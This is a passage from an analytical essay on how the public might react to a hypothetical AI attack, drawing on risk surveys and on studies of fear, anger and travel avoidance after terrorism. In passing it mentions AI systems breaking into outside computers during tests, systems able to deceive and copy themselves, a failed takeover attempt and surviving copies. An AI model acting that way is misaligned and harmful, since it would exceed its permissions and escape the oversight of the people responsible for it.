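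| AI divides society | 43.8 | 42.4 | 58.3 | 46.7 |

The last two rows show that the experts weren't calmer about everything. They also saw more risk than the public in AI knowing everything about them (74.4 against 60.8).

Some of the 119 experts surveyed had limited expertise. Eleven said they had only basic knowledge of AI, and half had worked in the field for five years or less. Most were in Germany, and the researchers found them through their own contacts and by emailing authors. The researchers also asked participants about the risk to themselves, which may be low for a professor even if the risk to society is high.

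A very different group of experts gives a much more alarming assessment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists in AI risks and governance from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025.

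The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, each rating only those they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk might cause over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant any of the following:

- more than a million deaths
- more than $100 billion in financial losses
- damage to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

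If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The two highest figures were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, cyberattack and copying itself, and 21.0 percent for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable precautions, both figures fell to about 12 percent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

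These estimates don't measure the chance of mass death. A single large hurricane can cost $100 billion, so an expert could expect a financial catastrophe from AI without expecting it to kill anybody. Adding the 18 figures together also wouldn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If the risks were independent, a 10 percent chance of each would make at least one 85 percent likely, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably related. They didn't ask for the chance that at least one would happen.

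The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who worry about AI are more likely to choose a career in AI risk and to volunteer for a survey about it. Specialists in a danger also tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Some of the gap between these estimates and the experts' comes from a much stricter definition of catastrophe, which in one case required around 800 million deaths.

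The two expert surveys don't contradict each other. Somebody could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and still give a low average risk rating to a list that includes self-driving cars and AI with a sense of humour. But the surveys make the comparison with nuclear power hard to apply. Critics of the public's fear of reactors could cite an official estimate of the worst accident and its odds. For AI, one group of experts is calmer than the public, another considers catastrophe a serious possibility within five years, and the accident record is too short to settle the question.

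### How much fear is too much?

Whether public fear of AI is outsized depends on the benchmark. Suppose that after an attack the public put the chance of an AI catastrophe within five years at 10 percent. That is less than half the Delphi experts' figure for dangerous capabilities, but nearly 30 times the forecasters' highest figure. Before calling the public irrational, a critic would have to say which experts are right and whether they were all estimating the same kind of catastrophe.

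A sudden rise in fear isn't proof of a mistake either. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI systems are badly controlled. If they are, the chance of an attack in any year is 20 percent, and otherwise it is 1 percent. Before any attack, the overall chance for the coming year is

0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029, or 2.9 percent.

Then an attack happens. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new chance that AI systems are badly controlled:

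(0.1 × 0.20) / 0.029 = 0.69, or 69 percent.

The chance of another attack in the following year is now 0.69 × 0.20 + 0.31 × 0.01, or about 14 percent. Even without any emotional reaction, this person should consider an attack almost five times as likely as before. Different starting beliefs could make the increase much smaller or larger, which is another reason sensible people might disagree about how frightened to be.

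People can still judge fear excessive without agreeing on how great the danger is. Fear is excessive if the precautions it leads to cause more harm than they could plausibly prevent, even on pessimistic assumptions. It is also excessive if it doesn't respond to evidence. For example, if investigators found the exact fault behind an attack and engineers removed it from every similar system, people should become at least somewhat less afraid.

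Researchers could test for probability neglect by telling a random half of a survey sample that experts put the chance of another attack at 1 percent, telling the other half 20 percent, and asking both how afraid they are and what they think the chance is. If the second group believed the higher figure but was no more afraid, people would be neglecting the odds, whatever the true odds were.

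## What would frightened people demand?

After an AI attack, people would probably demand stricter control of AI, but the kind of control would depend on whether they were mainly afraid or angry. Fear tends to make people avoid danger, while anger makes them want to punish whoever caused it. Most Americans already favour strict rules for AI, so an attack might affect how strict they want the rules to be, and how soon they want them, more than how many people want them.

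People want stricter regulation of the hazards they dread more. But that finding compares different hazards at one time, so it can't show how people's demands about AI would change after an attack. Nuclear power, for example, differs from microwave ovens in who runs it, what an accident could do and how easily people could manage without it. Any of these differences could help explain why people want it regulated more strictly.

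Better evidence comes from studies that measured people's emotions after a real attack or provoked emotions with news of an invented one. Nearly all of these studies concern terrorism, so they apply more closely to AI misuse than to an attack by an AI.

### Fear and anger after September 11

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, studied a nationally representative group of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to Carpenter (2003), in *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk*, the researchers measured people's fear and anger a few weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Two months after the attacks, they tried to change the same people's emotions by asking them to describe what about the attacks made them most afraid or most angry, then showing them news articles and images to strengthen that feeling.

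Fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. Angry people were more confident that the country could prevent further attacks and that they would stay safe. Frightened people became more pessimistic even about dangers unrelated to terrorism. People were already very alarmed before these shifts. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), they put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20 percent, and the average American's at 48 percent.

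Anger also increased support for deporting foreigners with invalid visas, and fear increased support for a more conciliatory foreign policy, even after the researchers took people's politics into account. Because the researchers changed people's emotions, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be.

Anger also seems to make people look for causes. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that Americans prompted to feel angry about September 11 gave more causal explanations for the attacks than those prompted to feel sad. The test didn't compare anger with fear, but the result suggests that an angry public would not accept "the system malfunctioned" as a full answer.

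### Expecting another attack and feeling afraid

People can think another attack is likely without feeling very anxious about it. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies*, Huddy, Feldman and colleagues (2005) measured the two reactions separately in telephone interviews with 1,549 American adults between October 2001 and March 2002. They based perceived threat mainly on how concerned people were about further attacks on the country, and anxiety mainly on how often they had felt anxious, scared, worried or frightened. Eighty-six percent were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but fewer than a third had felt scared or frightened "sometimes" or "very often".

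The table shows how support for five policies differed between people low and high in perceived threat, and between people low and high in anxiety. The differences are estimates for a white man with moderate, independent politics who was average in other respects.

| Policy | Overall support | High rather than low perceived threat | High rather than low anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| More military action, even with many US casualties | 72% | +21 points | −14 points |
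| US takes the leading role in solving world problems | 63% | +24 | −14 |
| Tighter visa restrictions | 85% | +19 | −5 |
| National identity card | 56% | +24 | +9 |
| Monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails | 31% | +16 | +7 |

People who perceived more threat were more supportive of every policy. Anxious people were less supportive of military action, perhaps because it might provoke retaliation against Americans. Anxiety made no statistically significant difference to support for the three domestic policies in the lower rows. This surprised Huddy and colleagues, who had thought anxious people might favour measures meant to keep them safe.

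If the same pattern held after an AI attack, the most anxious people would help restrain dangerous retaliation, but the demand for new rules would come from the larger number who calmly expected another attack. A survey that measured only fear could miss much of that demand.

However, the anxiety figures compare people who perceive the same level of threat, and anxiety and perceived threat were fairly closely correlated (0.57). If anxiety makes people expect more attacks, some of its effect on policy appears in the table under perceived threat. This may be one reason why the political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian reached a different conclusion. *Anxiety in Democratic Life* reports that anxiety increases support for protective policies, including potentially anti-democratic ones, on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change. The evidence that fear makes people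 avoid risky retaliation is therefore more consistent than the evidence on whether it makes them want more government protection.

### Anger may be more common than fear

Terrorism seems to anger Americans more often than it frightens them. In *Terrified or Enraged?*, Wayne (2023) gave some of 5,499 American adults an invented news report about an attack that killed at least two people. The attackers were either jihadists or white nationalists, and the victims were either civilians or soldiers. Of those who read it, 62 percent felt more anger than fear, and 18 percent felt more fear than anger.

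Wayne also asked some participants to write about what made them angry or afraid about terrorism. Both emotions seemed to increase support for retaliation, although the result for anger could more easily be due to chance. People's reasons differed, with anger increasing the wish to punish the attackers and fear increasing the wish to stop them from attacking again. This contrast is a little uncertain because the difference between the angry and frightened groups in their wish to punish was not statistically significant.

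Real attacks produced a similar but less uniform pattern. In more than 900,000 tweets from the week after each of 16 deadly attacks in the United States, angry words were significantly more common than anxious ones after nine attacks and less common after four.

Anger may change people's views on only a narrow range of policies. In *An Anger-Based Framework for Understanding Terrorism-Driven "Shifts to the Right"*, Eadeh and Lambert (2025) ran three experiments with 2,395 participants and found that anger, not fear, explained why thinking about Islamist terrorism made people more conservative. According to WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), angry participants became more supportive of aggressive military policies but did not change their views on abortion or big business. In earlier research by Eadeh, anger about threats to health care or the environment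 made people more supportive of liberal policies on those issues.

By this reasoning, anger after an AI attack would change what people want done about AI much more than their general politics. It might not even make them want stricter rules for other industries. But reading about terrorism in an experiment is milder than living through a national disaster, which could have broader effects.

### The system, its developer or a foreign state

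Wayne describes anger as a moral emotion that people feel when they see harm as deliberate and unjust and can blame somebody for it. After an AI attack, people would have to decide whom or what to be angry with. The table applies the terrorism findings to three possible targets of that anger. Its entries are predictions that no study has tested.

| Target | What fear would favour | What anger would favour |
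|---|---|---|
| The AI system | Shutting it down, finding any copies and taking similar systems offline | Destroying it as a punishment |
| Its developer | Outside testing, or a pause in development | Damages, fines and prosecutions |
| A foreign state | A treaty, and caution about escalation | Sanctions or retaliation |

Punishing an AI system makes little sense to people who see it as a tool, but it would make more sense to those who believed it had chosen to kill. Pauketat and colleagues' experiments suggest that many people would infer a mind from the system's autonomy. Shutting it down could satisfy both fear and anger, but frightened people would probably also want action against other systems built the same way.

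Existing polling suggests that the public would put most of the blame on the developer. After reports that AI systems had broken into outside computers during tests, YouGov asked people in Britain who was most responsible for such incidents. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent the government, and 7 percent the company whose computers the AI had entered.

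When YouGov asked what rules should be in place, 64 percent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and 61 percent wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42 percent) or industry self-regulation (24 percent). Liability makes a company pay for harm it has already caused, while testing rules are meant to prevent the next incident. Liability may therefore appeal more to angry people and testing rules to frightened ones, but the poll didn't measure either emotion. Liability is also meant to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them.

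These incidents hadn't killed anyone. If an AI attack did, more people might want to see executives in court and might also blame a government that had heard warnings and done little.

The studies of September 11 apply most directly if a foreign government misused AI to carry out an attack. Angry people would be more likely to want retaliation, while anxious people would be more likely to fear its consequences. People could also blame a foreign state for an attack it didn't order, for instance if one of its companies had built the system.

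After an AI attack, Republicans and Democrats could be equally frightened and still disagree about whether to punish a foreign government or an American company. In Wayne's experiment, Republicans were angrier than Democrats about jihadist attacks and more supportive of retaliation, while the reverse was true for attacks by white nationalists. When Wayne prompted everyone to feel angry, the partisan gap in support for retaliation shrank by more than half.

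### Why bans appeal more than gradual reductions

Probability neglect would tend to favour measures that promise to remove a danger completely. The experiment on electric shocks and lost money shows why. The amount people offered to avoid a 99 percent chance, minus the amount they offered to avoid a 1 percent chance, is roughly what they would pay to reduce the chance from 99 to 1 percent. The amount they offered to avoid the 1 percent chance is what they would pay to remove the remaining risk.

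| | Reducing the chance from 99% to 1% | Removing the last 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $17 | $1 |
| Electric shock | $3 | $7 |

Nearly all of the value comes from the large reduction when money is at stake, but for the shock, the last percentage point is worth more than the other 98 together. Different groups made the offers, so the exact amounts don't mean much, but the two patterns are very different.

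Suppose that a strict testing rule would cut the chance of another AI attack in the next year from 10 percent to 1 percent, and that a ban would cut it to zero. The testing rule would provide nine tenths of the ban's protection and let people keep using AI. Someone whose fear worked like fear of the shock would find the testing rule only slightly reassuring, because an attack would still be possible, and would see the ban as far better. A national ban probably wouldn't eliminate the risk, even though it sounds as if it would, because developers in other countries could carry on and copies of existing systems might survive.

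The same reasoning favours measures that people can see. The public can see a data centre close but can't see a probability fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. A politician who needed to calm the public within days would therefore have a good reason to close a data centre, even if better testing would prevent more attacks.

Governments sometimes adopt rules that aim close to zero. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) compares limits on pesticides in drinking water. The United States sets a separate limit for each pesticide, based on how toxic it is and what the limit would cost. The European Union applies the same limit of 0.1 micrograms per litre to almost all approved pesticides, as a "surrogate zero". The EU chose this limit as a deliberate precaution rather than in reaction to panic, so the example shows only that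 such rules are politically possible.

Clahsen and colleagues also describe what Dutch researchers call the risk regulation reflex, in which governments respond to an event with measures well out of proportion to the harm it did. Officials may do this because the public is angry or because they expect it to be, so strict rules could arrive before polls show much demand for them. Companies can react in a similar way. After a public outcry led by Greenpeace, Shell dropped its plan to dispose of the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the deep sea and dismantled it on land, which was allegedly the worse option.

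People who want a ban may still be weighing the odds. If nobody knows how likely another attack is, it is reasonable to stop until somebody can find out. People also accept some remaining risk from many familiar hazards. Most participants in the 2013 survey presumably kept driving, even though they wanted motor vehicles to be about eight times safer.

### Do people who see more risk in AI want stricter rules?

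*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. It uses a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults, who rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. The researchers averaged these four ratings to measure each person's perceived risk.

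In the survey, support on seven-point scales averaged 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. People who saw more risk were more supportive of both kinds of policy. Holding trust and demographic differences constant, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk (1.62 points) was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI (about 0.8 points) and 0.59 more for bans (about 1.0 points).

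Perceived risk was a stronger predictor than any kind of trust. People who trusted AI systems wanted fewer restrictions, and those who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow development. Trust in government had the opposite effect, presumably because people who want the government to restrict something have to believe it can. An attack would make AI seem riskier, which could increase demand for restrictions. But if it also convinced people that the government couldn't control AI, some of them might see less point in new regulations.

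Bullock and colleagues compared different people at one time, so their survey shows who is likely to want a ban now, but not how many people an attack would persuade. An attack that raised perceived risk by 1.6 points would not necessarily raise support for bans by a full point. Someone who dislikes technology may agree both that AI is dangerous and that governments should ban it, without either opinion causing the other. Comparisons between hazards have a similar limitation.

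In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested what people want from AI rules. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, they asked people to choose between invented proposals. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

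People chose proposals that prioritized safety roughly 56 percent of the time and those that prioritized innovation roughly 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. It appeared for AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China.

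People who saw AI as riskier, less predictable or more likely to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety. This fits the idea that an attack would increase demand for safety, but the link with perceived risk is a correlation, because Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals and not how risky people thought AI was.

Chinese participants preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. These results give less reason to expect frightened people to demand a treaty in the two countries that any treaty on advanced AI would need most.

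A person can also see AI as dangerous and still think the existing rules are enough. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's politics and on whether they considered the European Union's planned AI law adequate. A destructive attack would make it hard to believe that current rules were working, so it might persuade people who already thought AI was risky, but had trusted regulators to deal with it, to support new legal requirements.

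### What is left to change?

Before any AI attack, large majorities of Americans wanted more control of AI. In September 2026, 86 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll that companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. In the same poll, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Before the 2026 incidents, Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries such as China. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered them.

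These figures leave little room for growth, a problem known as a ceiling effect. If an attack persuaded half of the remaining 14 percent to support independent standards, the total would rise by only 7 points. Someone who saw only that increase might conclude that the attack had hardly affected opinion.

Huddy and colleagues had the same problem after September 11, when 90 percent of their respondents approved of President Bush. For a typical white independent man, high rather than low perceived threat raised the chance of approving by only 10 percentage points. For a black man who was a strong Democrat, it raised the chance by 30. Perceived threat had the same underlying strength in the statistical model for both men, but the second man's chance of approving could rise further because approval was lower in his group.

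Support for stricter measures has much more room to grow. Quinnipiac also gave people four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Only 30 percent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent said they should slow down.

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reported that just under two thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. In the same survey, nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures add up to well over 100 percent, so many people must have supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose one, most of those who wanted some restraint preferred slowing down.

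A simple model shows how unevenly an attack could affect such figures. Suppose people's support for each position follows a bell curve, and they say yes if their support is above a threshold. Suppose also that an attack raises everyone's support by half a standard deviation, an invented amount. The starting figures come from Quinnipiac, except the last, which comes from the voter poll Jain described.

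| Position | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should meet independent safety standards | 86% | 94% |
| Companies should stop until someone can evaluate safety | 30% | 49% |
| AI is one of the country's two most important issues | 6% | 15% |

The same change in feeling adds 8 points to the first figure and 19 to the second, and more than doubles the third. A real attack wouldn't move every opinion by the same amount, but the example shows why anyone measuring the public's reaction should ask how strict people want the rules to be and how much they care about them, as well as whether they want rules.

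### Would everyday harms mobilise people more?

Politicians can ignore a popular policy if few voters treat it as a priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this point in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and argue that talk of catastrophe is a poor way to make voters care more. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding out which messages succeed.

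In October 2025, researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four random messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

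Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine how quickly exponential processes grow, and they pay more attention to things that relate to their own lives. Losing a job or a child is easy to imagine, while an AI takeover is like nothing anyone has experienced. They also note that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

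If they are right, an AI attack might produce less lasting political pressure than its dread score suggests, and ordinary worries about work and family might do more to change the law. But the study only ranks messages against one another, so the theme in last place could still persuade many people. Participants also chose messages on a screen, and nobody checked whether they later signed a petition or contacted a politician. Even the jobs theme has a weakness, since people in focus groups cared deeply about employment but often saw protecting their own job as a personal responsibility rather than a political one.

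More importantly, the messages were about a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent exception to their argument, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted a nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They argue that it succeeded because people knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. A destructive AI attack would give people a similar point of reference. By the same reasoning, warnings about another attack could then work much better than warnings about extinction do.

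This applies less well to a failed takeover that killed few people. The danger could remain abstract for anyone who hadn't followed the details, and stories about jobs and children might still move more people. Campaigners might do best to connect those stories to the takeover attempt, for instance by telling parents that the company whose system tried to seize control also makes the chatbot their children use.

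## How would people behave, and how long would the fear last?

After an AI attack, many people would probably avoid AI for a while, just as many Americans avoided planes after September 11. The harm from this would depend on what they used instead. Fear would probably fall fastest in the first weeks or months, but it could stay high if nobody could be sure that every copy of the system had stopped. Laws passed during that time might stay in force long after most people had calmed down.

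### Planes, cars and road deaths

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), Gerd Gigerenzer argued that fear of flying after the attacks increased road deaths, because Americans flew less and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous. He estimated 353 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001.

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the analysis to a full year. Compared with the same months a year earlier, air travel fell 20 percent in October 2001, 17 percent in November and 12 percent in December. Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so he looked at how fast driving was growing, especially on the rural interstate highways that people use for long trips.

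| Period | Change from a year earlier, all roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

He then estimated the deaths in four steps:

1. For each month, he took the average number of fatal crashes from 1996 to 2000.
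2. He added nine crashes a month, because the numbers had been slightly higher than that average in early 2001.
3. He subtracted this baseline from the actual numbers. That left 317 extra crashes for October to December 2001 and 1,188 for January to September 2002, or 1,505 in all.
4. He multiplied by 1.06, the average number of deaths in a fatal crash, to get 1,595 extra deaths.

This is about six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes. The surplus averages about 125 crashes a month, which is close to the largest deviation in a normal month (about 115), so a surplus of that size in a single month would be weak evidence of a real change. But crashes stayed above the baseline for twelve months in a row and then returned to it.

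The driving figures are less clear about when the effect ended. The last row of the table compares each month with one from the year after the attacks, when driving was already unusually high. The 0.5 percent rise therefore means that driving had stopped growing quickly, but it doesn't show that people had gone back to their old habits.

### Was it fear, stress or the economy?

Alexander Rothman and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota concluded instead that stress had made people drive worse. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, they found that road deaths rose only in the Northeast, the region closest to the attack on New York. Fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also rose sharply there.

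In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) also doubted that Americans had driven more than usual in late 2001. Driving had grown by an average of 2.91 percent a year since 1970, so that period's growth of about 2.9 percent was normal by that standard.

Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis. Ayton and colleagues report that monthly driving per person in late 2001 rose 27.2 miles from a year earlier, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. Living near New York made only a small difference. Driving rose more in states with more highway miles and more cars per person, and traffic deaths rose most where driving rose most. People seem to have acted on their fear mainly where they had an easy alternative to flying.

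Both sides could be partly right. Driving grew about two percentage points faster after the September 11 attacks than in early 2001, and fatal crashes were roughly 4 percent above the baseline. The extra driving would therefore explain only about half of the extra crashes, unless those miles were unusually dangerous. Stress could account for some of the rest.

The economy is a less likely cause of the deaths. Reason's *Recession Gets the Credit for Lower Road Fatalities, Says Study* describes an analysis by Michael Sivak of the University of Michigan, who judged economic conditions the most important reason for a 26 percent fall in American road deaths between 2005 and 2011. If downturns make roads safer, the 2001 recession would have offset some of the extra deaths rather than caused them. But the recession and the inconvenience of new airport security could each explain part of the fall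 in flying.

All these studies use totals for states, regions or the whole country. Oliver Kuss questioned Gigerenzer's inference in a comment titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* National totals can't show that the people who avoided planes were the ones who died in cars.

### Madrid and London

Bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people in March 2004. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that Spaniards took fewer trains afterwards, but only for about two months, and did not switch to cars. Both road traffic and fatal crashes fell. Spain had fewer cars and better public transport than the United States. Spaniards had also lived through decades of terrorism, which may have made one more attack less shocking.

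London had experienced decades of bombings too, but its residents reacted for longer. In July 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people. Ayton and colleagues used earlier years to predict how many journeys people would have made without the attacks. Over about the next nine months, people made 55.6 million fewer underground journeys than predicted (7.1 percent). A survey of main roads counted 10.6 percent more cyclists. Car casualties did not rise, but 214 more cyclists than predicted were killed or injured in the second half of 2005.

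That last figure may be a little high. Cycling casualties were already almost 3 percent above the prediction in the first half of 2005, before the attacks. If that excess had continued regardless, the attacks would account for about 175 casualties.

The harm from switching depends on how much people switch and on how dangerous the substitute is:

extra deaths = journeys switched × (risk of the substitute − risk of the original)

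In 2004 there were 152.7 deaths per billion bicycle trips in London and 9.44 per billion underground trips. At those rates, even if every one of the 55.6 million missing journeys had become a bicycle trip, there would have been about eight extra deaths. Americans chose a more dangerous substitute, because they replaced long flights with long drives. Gigerenzer notes that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles.

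### What would avoiding AI look like?

People would probably most avoid AI that they can see and do without, such as a chatbot that helps a student write essays, whether or not it had anything to do with the attack. They couldn't easily avoid the AI inside banks, hospitals and power grids, and often wouldn't know it was there. A programmer whose employer has reorganised its work around AI might also have to keep using it.

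The table lists some substitutes people might choose. They are guesses, since no study has measured avoidance after an AI attack.

| What people avoid | What they might do instead | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice from a chatbot | Wait and see | A serious illness goes untreated for longer |
| Self-driving taxis | Drive themselves | More crashes, if they drive worse than the taxis |
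| A big company's chatbot | Run a free model at home | Fewer safeguards, and nobody watching for misuse |
| A bank that uses AI | Withdraw their savings in cash | Theft, or a run on the bank |
| A power grid that uses AI | Buy a petrol generator | Carbon monoxide poisoning |

Avoiding AI could also do some good. Someone who stops asking a chatbot about chest pain might see a doctor sooner. Without figures for the risks of using AI and of avoiding it, we can't tell whether avoidance would do more harm than good.

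Managers and regulators would decide whether to avoid AI used inside institutions. A hospital could switch off software that detects early signs of infection, and its patients would face the consequences whether or not they were afraid. Something similar may have happened on Britain's railways. After a fatal crash at Hatfield in October 2000, the regulator imposed speed limits that delayed many trains. Ayton and colleagues mention claims that frustrated passengers switched to the roads, where some of them died. If so, these passengers were avoiding delays rather than a dreaded risk.

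### How quickly does fear fade?

A single survey can't show how fast fear fades. *The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) reports that two months after September 11, 21 percent of people in a national survey were very afraid and 23 percent were somewhat afraid. In Huddy and colleagues' interviews from around that time, fewer than a third had felt scared or frightened at least sometimes. The questions differed, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure a decline.

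Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, are more useful. Burns, Peters and Slovic (2012), in *Risk Perception and the Economic Crisis*, questioned a national panel seven times between late September 2008 and October 2009 about their savings, investments, retirement and jobs. At least 600 people answered each survey, and 413 answered all seven. Perceived risk generally fell fastest early in the crisis and then levelled off.

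The first survey took place at the peak of the crisis, so the panel can't show whether people ever became as calm as they were before it. Burns (2016), in *Financial Crisis*, records an eighth survey in August 2011, and only 325 people answered all eight. Those who stayed for three years may have been more interested in the economy, or more worried about it, than those who dropped out.

Fear of other hazards has faded when nothing further happened. Trumbo, Meyer and colleagues (2014) surveyed 201 people on the American Gulf Coast just after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and again after two quiet years, when they saw hurricanes as less of a risk. Johnson and Mayorga found that Americans' perceived risk from the Zika virus also fell, but perceived risk to the country fell more slowly among people who followed the news more closely. After an AI attack, constant coverage of the investigation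 might keep some people worried for longer, although worry may also lead people to follow the news.

### A simulated city

Burns and Slovic built a computer model of how fear spreads through a city of one million adults. In each simulation, an event at a theme park endangers 1,000 people and kills 500 of them. Everyone in the city begins with their usual level of concern, and can then become concerned or fearful. The process works like this:

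1. **Investigation.** The event triggers an investigation. How quickly it grows depends mostly on the event's "risk signal", which is much the same as its signal value. The risk signal has a weight of 0.85, the casualties 0.10 and public fear 0.05.
2. **Coverage.** The investigation gives television something to report, and more people become aware of the danger.
3. **Alarm.** News reports make some people concerned and some concerned people fearful. As perceived risk rises, both news and conversations affect people more.
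4. **Conversation.** Fearful people talk to concerned people and frighten some of them, who then frighten others. This is a reinforcing loop, because fear produces more fear. Fear also adds slightly to the investigation and the coverage, which creates a second loop.
5. **Calming down.** Television moves on, the investigation winds down, and there are fewer people left to frighten. Social services, religious groups and others reassure people. These are balancing loops, which reduce fear.

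Decision Research's *Estimating the Impact of a Terrorist Attack on an Urban Area* describes another reinforcing loop, in which frightened people avoid an area, the media report this, and the reports frighten more people. News that millions of people were deleting their chatbots could spread fear in the same way.

In the model, the number of people who calm down each day is roughly

(fearful people − 100,000) / delay

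where the delay is the time in days that the community needs to help people, and 100,000 is the number of fearful people it will tolerate. With 850,000 fearful people and a three-day delay, 250,000 would calm down in a day. With a five-day delay, only 150,000 would. News and conversation frighten many of them again, so the total falls much more slowly than these numbers suggest. The full model also adjusts the rate for perceived risk.

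The simulations compared three events with the same number of deaths:

| Event | Risk signal | Length of investigation | Fearful after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax attack | 1.0 | 60 days | 44% |
| Bombing | 0.8 | 30 days | 24% |
| Accidental propane explosion | 0.3 | 10 days | 20% |

After the anthrax attack, more than 85 percent of the city became fearful within days. Two months later, television coverage had almost disappeared, but 44 percent were still fearful. Cato Unbound calls this tendency for fear to rise quickly and fall slowly "psychological inertia". The share still fearful after two months also depended on how quickly help came: 20 percent with a one-day delay, 44 percent with a three-day delay, and 62 percent with a five-day delay.

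The 44 percent equals the combined 21 and 23 percent from the national survey after September 11, but the match is limited support for the model. The survey covered a whole country after a different and much larger attack, and Burns and Slovic warn that the two figures may not measure fear in the same way. They also used their own judgment for many of the model's inputs. The finding that terrorism causes more fear than an accident follows largely from the risk signals they assigned, although they based those partly on survey answers.

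The model is more useful for showing why an unresolved threat could prolong fear. The bombing and the anthrax attack frightened about the same share of people at first, but fear lasted longer after the anthrax attack, largely because the investigation took longer. After an AI attack, investigators might have to search for copies of the system on computers around the world, which could take much longer than 60 days.

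### What if copies are still running?

A simpler calculation can show how a second attack or a continuing threat would change the curve. All of the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 20 percent of the public is afraid of AI before an attack, and 80 percent just after it. Fear then falls towards a new normal level of 30 percent, and half of the remaining gap disappears every two months:

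F(t) = B + (P − B) × (1/2)^(t/h)

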